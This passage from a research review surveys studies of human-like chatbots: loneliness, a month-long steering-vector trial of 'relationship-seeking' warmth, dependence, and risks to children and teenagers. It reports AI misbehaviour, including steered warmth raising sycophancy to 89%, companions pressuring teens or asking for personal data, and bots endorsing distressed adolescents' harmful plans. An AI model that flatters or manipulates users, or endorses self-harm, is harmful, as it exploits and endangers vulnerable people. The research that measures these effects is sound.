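Some of the features that might give a chatbot influence also make it helpful. Earlier research led by De Freitas, who also led the farewell study, found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness. Li and colleagues report that it did so more than several other activities and, in some settings, about as much as talking with a person. It seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard. They described the chatbot as attentive and said it asked follow-up questions and remembered what they had told it. People who had not tried a companion tended to underestimate how much it would help.

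Evidence from therapy chatbots is similar. In the pooled analysis that Li and colleagues describe, these chatbots moderately reduced symptoms of depression, and how well they worked depended strongly on whether users felt understood. A rule that made every chatbot cold and impersonal might therefore reduce the benefits along with the risks.

There is much less evidence for lasting benefits. Li and colleagues rate short-term relief from therapy chatbots as well supported in some settings, but describe the evidence on loneliness and open-ended companions as still emerging. A user could also feel better after a conversation but see less of other people over the following months, which short experiments can't detect.

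Still, a chatbot can, to some extent, be warm without manipulating its user. It can ask about someone's day and remember the answer without objecting when they leave, and the audit of Flourish suggests that a supportive product can do this in practice. Li and colleagues would like companion chatbots to help users connect with other people, for example by letting a user rehearse a difficult conversation or suggesting that they message a friend.

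## What happens to people who talk with a human-like AI for weeks?

The farewell experiments lasted less than half an hour, so they can't show whether people who keep talking to a warm chatbot grow attached to it, get bored with it or end up lonelier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) followed people for four weeks while varying how hard an AI tried to befriend them.

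### A model with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, call this behaviour relationship-seeking. It includes joking, expressing emotions, claiming human experiences and showing an interest in the relationship. They used a steering vector to control it rather than instructing the model to be friendly or distant, because a participant can often undo such an instruction by asking for a different tone.

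A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many steps before it produces the next word. A steering vector, v, is one more list of numbers, which researchers add partway through:

new internal numbers = old internal numbers + λ × v

Kirk and colleagues found v using about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a distant one. They looked for a v that made the friendly replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and the trials used five values: −1 (the coldest and most formal), −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), 0.5 and 1 (the warmest).

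In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available Meta model, for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths, a subject (personal and emotional matters, or debates about UK policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started finished. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered more questions a month later. Comparing the two trials gives an idea of what repeated conversations add, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so this comparison is weaker than those within each trial.

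Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, over a slightly wider range of steering strengths than the trials used. Participants with a warm AI therefore probably also had a more flattering one, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

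Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling they call separation distress.

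After one conversation, people rated the warm versions (both positive strengths) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (both negative strengths) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about as much. A company that trains a model on people's first reactions would therefore overestimate how much people will value its warmth later.

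Separation distress, by contrast, increased over the month in every group. It averaged 6 points higher with a warm AI and also increased slightly faster. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may be a reaction to the coming loss more than a steady growth in attachment.

The table shows how warmth and subject affected other ratings, on scales from 0 to 100. Most of these ratings are averages over the month, but the one for intention to seek AI companionship is from the end of the trial.

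| Rating | Warm AI compared with cold | Personal subjects compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
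| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Talking about personal matters with a chatbot increased reliance on it more than the chatbot's warm manner did. So even a fairly reserved chatbot might encourage reliance if people bring their troubles to it every day.

Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people find an AI off-putting when it displays too much emotion or claims to have a human life. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by almost one point a year, and the typical 2025 model behaved like the steered model at a strength of about 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore moving towards the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. The comparison doesn't cover models released after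 2025.

Liking the AI and wanting it both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence may be forming.

To compare the risks, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

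number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with a warm AI than with a cold one. The published figures imply rates of roughly 25% and 21%, which means about one extra case for every 23 people who used the warm AI instead of the cold one. The difference was larger, at 9 points, between people who discussed personal matters with a warm AI and people who discussed politics with a cold one. Their rates were roughly 27% and 18%, or about one extra case for every 11 people.

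The "harm" here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis of addiction. It depends only on whether liking and wanting rose or fell, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. People with a warm AI also began by liking it more, which left more room for a decline, and on average they still found it more engaging at the end than others found the cold AI. Overall, 23% of people showed the pattern, which is not alarming in itself, because about 28% would have shown it if liking and wanting had changed independently of each other. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence of harm, especially for the combination of warmth and personal conversation. The result for warmth alone was borderline.

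Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session. Warm versions did not receive clearly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The goodbyes suggest that repeated contact creates some attachment, but they are weaker evidence that warmth does.

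### A better mood but no better health

Conversations with a warm AI improved people's mood slightly more than those with a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group seemed to have improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, though this rests on the weaker comparison between the two trials.

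Memory also had almost no effect on liking, attachment or health, although users' accounts of feeling recognised might suggest otherwise. Participants did notice it, rating the AI's apparent memory 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. One reason for the small effect may be that a warm manner made an AI seem more personal even without memory. But an AI has little to remember from a month of short chats, so memory might have a stronger effect on someone who has used a companion for years.

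A month of talking with a warm AI also led people to rate AI systems in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings. A single session did not change the belief that AI really is conscious, so this effect seems to require repeated contact.

Each week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charity donations with the AI so that the researchers could measure its influence. Kirk and colleagues are publishing those results separately. Their results so far show that warmth can increase attachment, but not whether attached users are easier to persuade.

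### The ChatGPT trial and the problem of heavy use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested whether voice makes a chatbot more or less harmful than text. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations, have non-personal ones or choose the subject freely, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants had to talk with ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for four weeks, and could talk longer.

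The study measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as difficulty cutting down. An early version of the paper, from March 2025, suggested that voice and subject both made some difference, but the revised version, from October, reports no significant effect of either. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in.

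Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but they chose how long to talk to the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. The link between heavy use and loneliness therefore doesn't show that long conversations made people lonely. Someone who was lonely after a breakup might have talked to the chatbot more, and an illness that kept someone else at home could have both made them lonely and given them more time to chat. To find out whether longer use is harmful, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

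In both trials, well-being depended little on the features that were varied. The results seem to conflict on personal conversations, which increased reliance in the Kirk trial but had no significant effect on dependence in the Fang trial. The trials used different questionnaires, and Kirk's comparison group debated politics, which may be an unusually impersonal use of a chatbot. The Kirk trial also had about three times as many people for each conversation topic, so it could detect smaller effects. Fang's result doesn't contradict the finding about warmth, because the Fang trial didn't include anything like Kirk's range from very cold to very warm.

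Both trials involved only adults, so they provide no direct evidence about minors. They also provide little evidence about people in crisis. Even if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely include no cases. Four weeks is also a short time. The main conversations in the Kirk trial totaled at most about three and a half hours, which some companion users might spend in a day or two. Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without AI for the whole month, so they can't show whether participants would have been better off without it.

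### Do other people start to seem less satisfying?

A chatbot could affect someone's relationships even if it doesn't make them lonely within a month. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with an AI every other day for three weeks or didn't use the study's AI. One version of the AI affirmed whatever the user thought, another was neutral, and a third challenged the user.

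Participants who used the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with others, so the change was in how they experienced that time. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, perhaps because a friend who sometimes disagrees seems less understanding after three weeks of constant agreement. The gap between the two ratings was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

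Participants in the Ibrahim trial felt increasingly understood by the AI as the weeks passed, whereas those in the Kirk trial felt less understood over time. The AI's memory of earlier conversations can't explain the difference, because the chat history in the Ibrahim trial was erased after every conversation. The subject of the conversations might explain it, because everyone in the Ibrahim trial discussed personal problems.

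People may also become more willing to turn to AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial with OpenAI and found that participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations became personal. In separate experiments, people chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But after five minutes with an AI, even people who had wanted a human were more willing to choose an AI next time. That willingness could be harmless, or even helpful for someone with nobody to talk to at night. It becomes a problem if the AI replaces people who would have been available.

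### Loneliness as a cause and an effect

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots and that chatbots make people lonelier. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

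Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.ai and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the time of the first survey tended to do so at the second as well. In the second survey, heavier users saw other people less and had lower well-being, and less in-person contact statistically accounted for much of the link between use and well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced it or whether people who already had little contact turned to chatbots. The loss of almost two-thirds of the sample also makes the result less certain.

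The best evidence that AI use itself can cause loneliness comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 US users of ChatGPT to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, when they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

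However, the explanation may have little to do with human-like features. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. Someone who gets practical help from ChatGPT, such as a recipe, has one less reason to contact other people, even if the chatbot's tone is formal.

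The heaviest daily users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did. This also doesn't fit a simple reading of Fang's link between heavy use and loneliness, in which every extra minute makes people lonelier. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more. Giving up AI did not improve mood or general well-being. Two weaknesses of the experiment are that participants knew which group they were in, and that only 74% of the one-day group finished, compared with 86% of the two-week group.

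Longer trials of companion chatbots have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being compared with students who did not have it. In another study, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned student did, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion with word games among 183 people and found no overall effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. These results don't necessarily conflict. A companion designed for well-being may affect people differently from one designed for romance, and talking to an AI may help more than talking to no one but less than talking to a friend.

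### Are lonely people at greater risk?

Even if the average effect is near zero, AI companions could help some users and harm others. The effect may depend on how lonely the user is, because a lonely person may have no other source of comfort, while someone with many friends may treat a companion as a pastime. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being.

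Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) argue in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* that the more an AI companion satisfies someone's need for connection, the more dependent that person may become, especially if they are lonely and have few other ways to meet that need. In their survey of 666 adult users in China, people who saw their chatbot as more human-like also reported more dependence. Part of that link may come from the questions themselves, since the measures of human-likeness and dependence both included feeling understood. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it also can't show whether the loneliness, the dependence or the impression of a human-like partner came first.

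Other evidence suggests that lonely people may benefit most. Liu and colleagues cite a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using AI companions and higher well-being was strongest among the very lonely. Both could be true if companions comfort people but reduce the time they spend with others. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely people to use a companion or go without one, and follow them long enough to see whether their friendships changed.

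## Why might children and teenagers be easier to influence?

The month-long trials of warm chatbots and the experiments on farewells and political persuasion involved only adults. Psychologists give four main reasons to expect stronger effects on minors: young people have less control over their impulses, care more about social approval, are still working out who they are, and may not understand what a chatbot is. Researchers have studied the last of these with chatbots, but the evidence for the other three comes mostly from older research into how young people respond to other people.

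### Impulses, approval and identity

Teenagers may find it harder to control their impulses because their brains are still developing. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the American Psychological Association, Prinstein (2025) says that the brain regions that make attention and praise rewarding mature quickly at the start of puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan and restrain themselves, isn't mature until the mid-twenties. A fourteen-year-old might therefore enjoy a chatbot's praise more than an adult would and find it harder to stop chatting.

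That last step is an inference, because the brain research that Prinstein cites for the mismatch dates from 2002 to 2016, before today's chatbots existed. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, adds that adolescents can reason well in neutral situations but are more likely to take risks when emotions, social feedback or immediate rewards are involved. If so, parents have more reason to worry about a companion chatbot than a homework helper.

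Children and teenagers seem to be swayed more than adults by other people's opinions. For *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (2015), Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum to rate how risky various activities were, such as crossing the street on a red light. The visitors then saw a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or adults, but was in fact random, and rated the activity again. Children aged 8 to 11 moved 33% of the way towards the other rating, compared with 27% at ages 12 to 14, 18% at 15 to 18, 12% at 19 to 25 and 7% among older adults.

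The 12- to 14-year-olds were also the only group that followed teenagers more than adults. A chatbot that plays a classmate might therefore influence them more than one that plays a teacher, although nobody in the museum thought the ratings came from a machine. Being easily influenced can also be good for a child. *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* reports that influence towards both helpful and harmful behaviour declined between ages 11 and 18. The same openness might make a lonely twelve-year-old more likely to call a friend if a chatbot encouraged it.

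Identity may explain part of this decline. In *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, about 780 people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, then learned what someone else preferred. Younger people shifted more towards the other person's preferences, apparently because they were less sure of their own. But the correlation with age was only −0.10, so age accounted for about 1% of the differences between people, and many adults must have been easier to sway than many teenagers. This experiment didn't involve chatbots either.

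*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether robots could influence adults and children. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The correct answer was obvious, but three small humanoid robots all gave the same wrong answer first. Twenty adults who heard the robots did as well as adults who worked alone, although human accomplices misled another group of adults. But 22 children aged 7 to 9 did worse with the robots than classmates did alone, and 74% of their mistakes on these questions matched the robots' answer.

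The children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots. Vollmer and colleagues also did not test children alongside human accomplices, so they couldn't tell whether robots were less persuasive than other children. They did not test anyone between 10 and 17, and a toy-sized talking robot is quite different from a chatbot on a phone. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that children will resist a machine just because adults do.

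### What children think a chatbot is

Understanding of AI improves with age, but not steadily. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which three- and four-year-olds were especially likely to think that responsive machines had emotions or intentions. Children aged 5 to 12 tended to see generative AI as a tool for making things, but older children did not always have a better understanding of how it worked.

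Many children also overestimate how reliable chatbots are. *What Parents Can See* (2026) cites evidence that some middle-school students think chatbots are always correct. One Chinese student in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) described choosing option B on a question they were unsure about, then hearing from a chatbot that the answer was D. "I'll definitely believe it," the student said. But children who trust a chatbot about schoolwork may not trust it as a friend. Students in the same study tended to avoid emotional conversations with AI, and those who had tried them found them superficial.

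Children can also mean something different by "trust" than researchers do. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), some children deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and called them trustworthy because they did what they were built to do. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the design justified, while high-school students were more discerning. This age difference is an exploratory finding.

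Prinstein goes further, telling senators that young people are more likely to trust information from AI than from their parents and teachers. Judging by their titles, the two works cited for this are about social media use and advice for parents and early childhood educators. The claim may be true, but it needs better support.

### A chatbot that cares and one that says it can't

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested whether young adolescents prefer a chatbot that talks like a friend. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot says that it cares and is proud of the student, and adds, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent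 version, it mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students go through. Both conversations are under 180 words and encourage the student to speak to the group.

Of the adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. If the 31 adolescents who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure are included, about 60% preferred the relational one. Parents, who were choosing for their child, were more cautious. Of those who expressed a view, 53% preferred the relational chatbot, 29% preferred the transparent one and 18% liked both equally.

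The adolescents also rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| Rating by adolescents | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The difference in emotional closeness was the largest and most certain. The difference in trust was smaller, and Kim and colleagues don't list it among the results that held up after they adjusted for earlier AI use and mental health diagnoses. The difference in helpfulness was larger than the one in trust but could be due to chance. They therefore conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but the experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot can drop the friendly language without seeming less helpful.

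Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. They also had worse peer relationships than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents are especially drawn to a relational style. The anxiety scores suggest a milder interpretation, because adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were about as anxious as a typical adolescent, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one were somewhat less anxious than average. The groups scored 51 and 45 respectively, on a scale where 50 is average and most people score between 40 and 60. The study also can't show whether anxiety led to the preference.

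This experiment tested which chatbot participants preferred, but not whether either could manipulate them. Nobody talked with either chatbot, and neither one tried to change a participant's mind or keep them online. A child might choose the warm reply for the same reason they would choose a kind teacher. First impressions can also mislead, since the adults in the Kirk trial found warmth less appealing over the month. To test for manipulation, researchers would have to use both styles to push adolescents towards some choice and compare how many gave in to each.

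The transparent chatbot was cooler in tone as well as more honest about being a machine. Kim and colleagues did not test one that comforted the student warmly while making clear that it was a program. Such a chatbot might have kept much of the appeal.

### Does a less human appearance help?

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of children and chatbots based on language models. Ten of the studies featured characters that did not look human, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon, and children still treated them as social beings. Jayathilake and Ma infer that a coherent, responsive conversation is enough to create the impression of a mind, whatever the character looks like. They doubt that giving a chatbot a robot's face would do much to stop children from treating it as a person.

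This fits the experiment with adults in which a human name, emoji and casual style made only a small difference. But the review did not pool experiments that changed a chatbot's appearance but not its conversation. Children also know talking animals from stories, so an emu may lead them to imagine a personality when a plain text box would not.

The review also compares children at three stages of development, roughly ages 2 to 7, 7 to 11, and 12 and over. Children at every stage described chatbots as friends. When a chatbot stopped working, some said it was hungry, tired or dead, and such physical explanations were most typical of the youngest. Only children from about age seven shared secrets and family conflicts with chatbots. Only adolescents treated a chatbot as a romantic partner or deliberately abused one to provoke a reaction, but both findings come from a single study.

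These age boundaries are approximate. Jayathilake and Ma counted a study under every stage its participants covered, and many studies did not report exact ages. Most of the studies were also short and used educational chatbots, so they reveal little about how a child's relationship with a companion develops over months.

Many children held two views of the chatbot at once. A child might explain that people had programmed it and then ask for its favourite colour. Jayathilake and Ma call this dual consciousness and consider it protective, because the child remains aware that the character is a machine. They describe it as largely absent in the youngest children, although their table records two of its four forms at that age. The youngest clearly lacked the ability to recognise a chatbot's statements about its own limits, so a reminder such as "I am an AI" may be least useful to the children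 who most need it.

### Teenagers who know it is software

Teenagers usually know that chatbots aren't people. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who opposes companion chatbots for minors, acknowledges in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025) that young people "know the companions are fantasy". One teenager quoted in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) felt praised and appreciated by ChatGPT and Gemini, but concluded that the exchanges were "just artificial connection" and like talking to a mirror.

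A chatbot's responsiveness and memory can create emotional attachment even in users who understand that it is artificial, according to earlier research cited in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. That finding concerns users in general, so it doesn't show that teenagers are more vulnerable than adults. Some teenagers may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. *What Parents Can See* mentions a 2018 study in which teenagers expected conversational agents to be good listeners because the agents had no emotions, and to keep secrets because they were outside the teenagers' social world.

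Some teenagers also use AI companions to practise talking to people, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Neugnot-Cerioli thinks that rehearsing a difficult conversation could especially help teenagers who are socially anxious or have no trusted adult to ask. The main objection is that a chatbot may be too easy a partner. Prinstein argues that young people learn empathy and compromise by working through disagreements, which they can't do with a chatbot that always agrees. To settle this, researchers would have to test whether practising with a chatbot improves later conversations with people.

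Direct comparisons between minors and adults are scarce. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* found that the youngest of four generations of US participants rated an AI system as the least human-like, while baby boomers gave it higher ratings on average. This goes against the idea that younger people always see AI as human-like more readily, but the study compared only adults. Among 11- to 15-year-olds, Kim and colleagues found no link between age and seeing the chatbots as human-like. Neugnot-Cerioli warns that findings from adults "do not automatically generalize to adolescents". For now, the claim that chatbots can influence minors more easily than adults seems fairly well supported for children under about ten, plausible for young adolescents and largely untested for seventeen-year-olds.

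### How to test influence without harming minors

Researchers have good reasons not to give teenagers and adults the same manipulative chatbot and compare the results, although that would be the obvious test of whether teenagers are easier to influence. The adults who talked with Google's manipulative chatbot could decide for themselves whether to take part, and they risked a few dollars at most. A child generally can't give legal consent, so researchers ask a parent for consent and the child for agreement, as Kim and colleagues did. Asking a parent to approve a month with a chatbot meant to make their child dependent is hard to justify. The child would gain nothing, and the attachment might outlast the study. Revealing the manipulation afterwards could also hurt a thirteen-year-old who had come to think of the chatbot as a friend.

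Ethics committees allow some deception. One approved the random ratings in the Science Museum experiment as a minor deception, with parents' consent for participants under 18. A similar experiment could present the ratings as a chatbot's opinion and compare age groups at little risk, though it wouldn't measure dependence.

Researchers can also test chatbots without involving minors. Researchers from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, working with Vasan's laboratory, posed as teenagers on three companion apps. When one of them mentioned hearing voices and wanting to go into the woods, the companion replied that it sounded like an adventure. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers presented ten chatbots with six harmful plans from fictional troubled teenagers. The two companion bots endorsed the plans 58% of the time, and the eight therapy bots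 did so 25% of the time. Tests like these measure what a chatbot does, but not how a real teenager would respond.

Researchers can use public posts to study real experiences without exposing anyone to a new risk. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), an ethics board decided that analysing such posts did not count as research on human subjects. But researchers can't easily verify a poster's age, and people who write about overreliance are not typical users. Surveys that follow the same teenagers over time can at least show what came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large survey of this kind in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, though something else in the teenagers' lives could have caused both.

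Experiments are easier to defend when researchers expect the participants to benefit. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a trial in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it, and a version that gave hints reduced the problem. Researchers could similarly take teenagers who already have an AI companion and randomly give some of them a version that makes fewer emotional claims or lets them leave without protest. This would test whether human-like features influence minors while reducing their exposure to those features. Companies are in the best position to run such trials, because outside researchers have little access to their data and a model can change before a study is finished.

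## What harms to young users have surveys and usage data found?

Most experiments on minors are ruled out, so researchers usually ask young people about their experiences or study their writing. The main recent surveys cover the United States, where most teenagers and nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot.

### How many young people use chatbots, and for what?

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those surveyed, 65% had used AI in their free time. The share rose with age, from 36% of nine-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of teenagers used AI every week.

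*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 from autumn 2025. The survey found that 64% used chatbots, most often to look for information (57%) or get help with schoolwork (54%). Only 16% had ever used one for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Other surveys report much higher rates of companion use. The Child Mind Institute cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions at least once and 52% used them at least a few times a month. Much of the gap comes from how "companion" is defined. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 72% includes teenagers who used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for role-play, casual chat, sharing their feelings or practising social skills. A teenager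 who once rehearsed an apology with ChatGPT could therefore count as a companion user.

The setting of a survey may also affect its results. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group. It found that 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. The JED Foundation surveyed young people in schools, whereas Pew recruited them through their parents. A teenager answering at home may be less willing to admit to confiding in a chatbot.

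### What teenagers say chatbots have done to them

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, asked 3,466 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful experience with chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* summarises the results, which appeared in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. The survey found that 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot at least once. Nearly a third said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and about 23% had felt manipulated or pressured. Between 13% and 19% said a chatbot had encouraged behaviour such as breaking the law, taking risks or harming themselves.

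Overall, 47.1% reported at least one of the 13 experiences, but the university's summary gives this as a share of "the teens surveyed" in one place and of users in another. If the figure is a share of users, about 28% of all teenagers have had such an experience. If it is a share of all teenagers, about 78% of users have. The first reading is more likely, because Hinduja refers to "nearly half of young users" and Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, also treats the figure as a share of users. On that reading, about 14% of all teenagers have felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot.

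The total includes experiences that range in seriousness from an unwelcome personal question to encouragement of self-harm. Feeling manipulated is also an imperfect measure of manipulation, because teenagers may not notice a hidden tactic, or may report manipulation when they only disliked a blunt but honest reply.

Thirteen-year-olds reported several of these harms more often than older teenagers, including pressure to reveal secrets and encouragement of self-harm. That fits the evidence that people become harder to influence as they grow up. But boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than others. Hinduja and Patchin found the difference by sexual orientation counterintuitive, because earlier studies had found greater online risks among LGBTQ+ youth. Some groups may contain more teenagers who exaggerate or answer carelessly, which is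 hard to distinguish from real differences in exposure in a survey.

### What young people type

Maheux and colleagues studied what 3,363 users under 18 typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The users' parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records what a child types, so the data don't depend on young people's memory or honesty. A language model sorted the text into themes, and its decisions largely agreed with those of human readers on a test sample.

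The table shows the share of users who ever typed something on each theme, and the share of days on which that theme came up. A day here means one person's use of one app on one date. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often the theme recurred among those who raised it.

| Theme | Users | Days | Average days per user who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool, such as for homework | 83% | 62% | 9.4 |
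| Chatting as if with a friend | 25% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Violence | 21% | 15% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% | 11.8 |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% | 7.1 |
| Practising for real social situations | 15% | 3% | 2.4 |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Support for anger or frustration | 8% | 1% | 2.3 |

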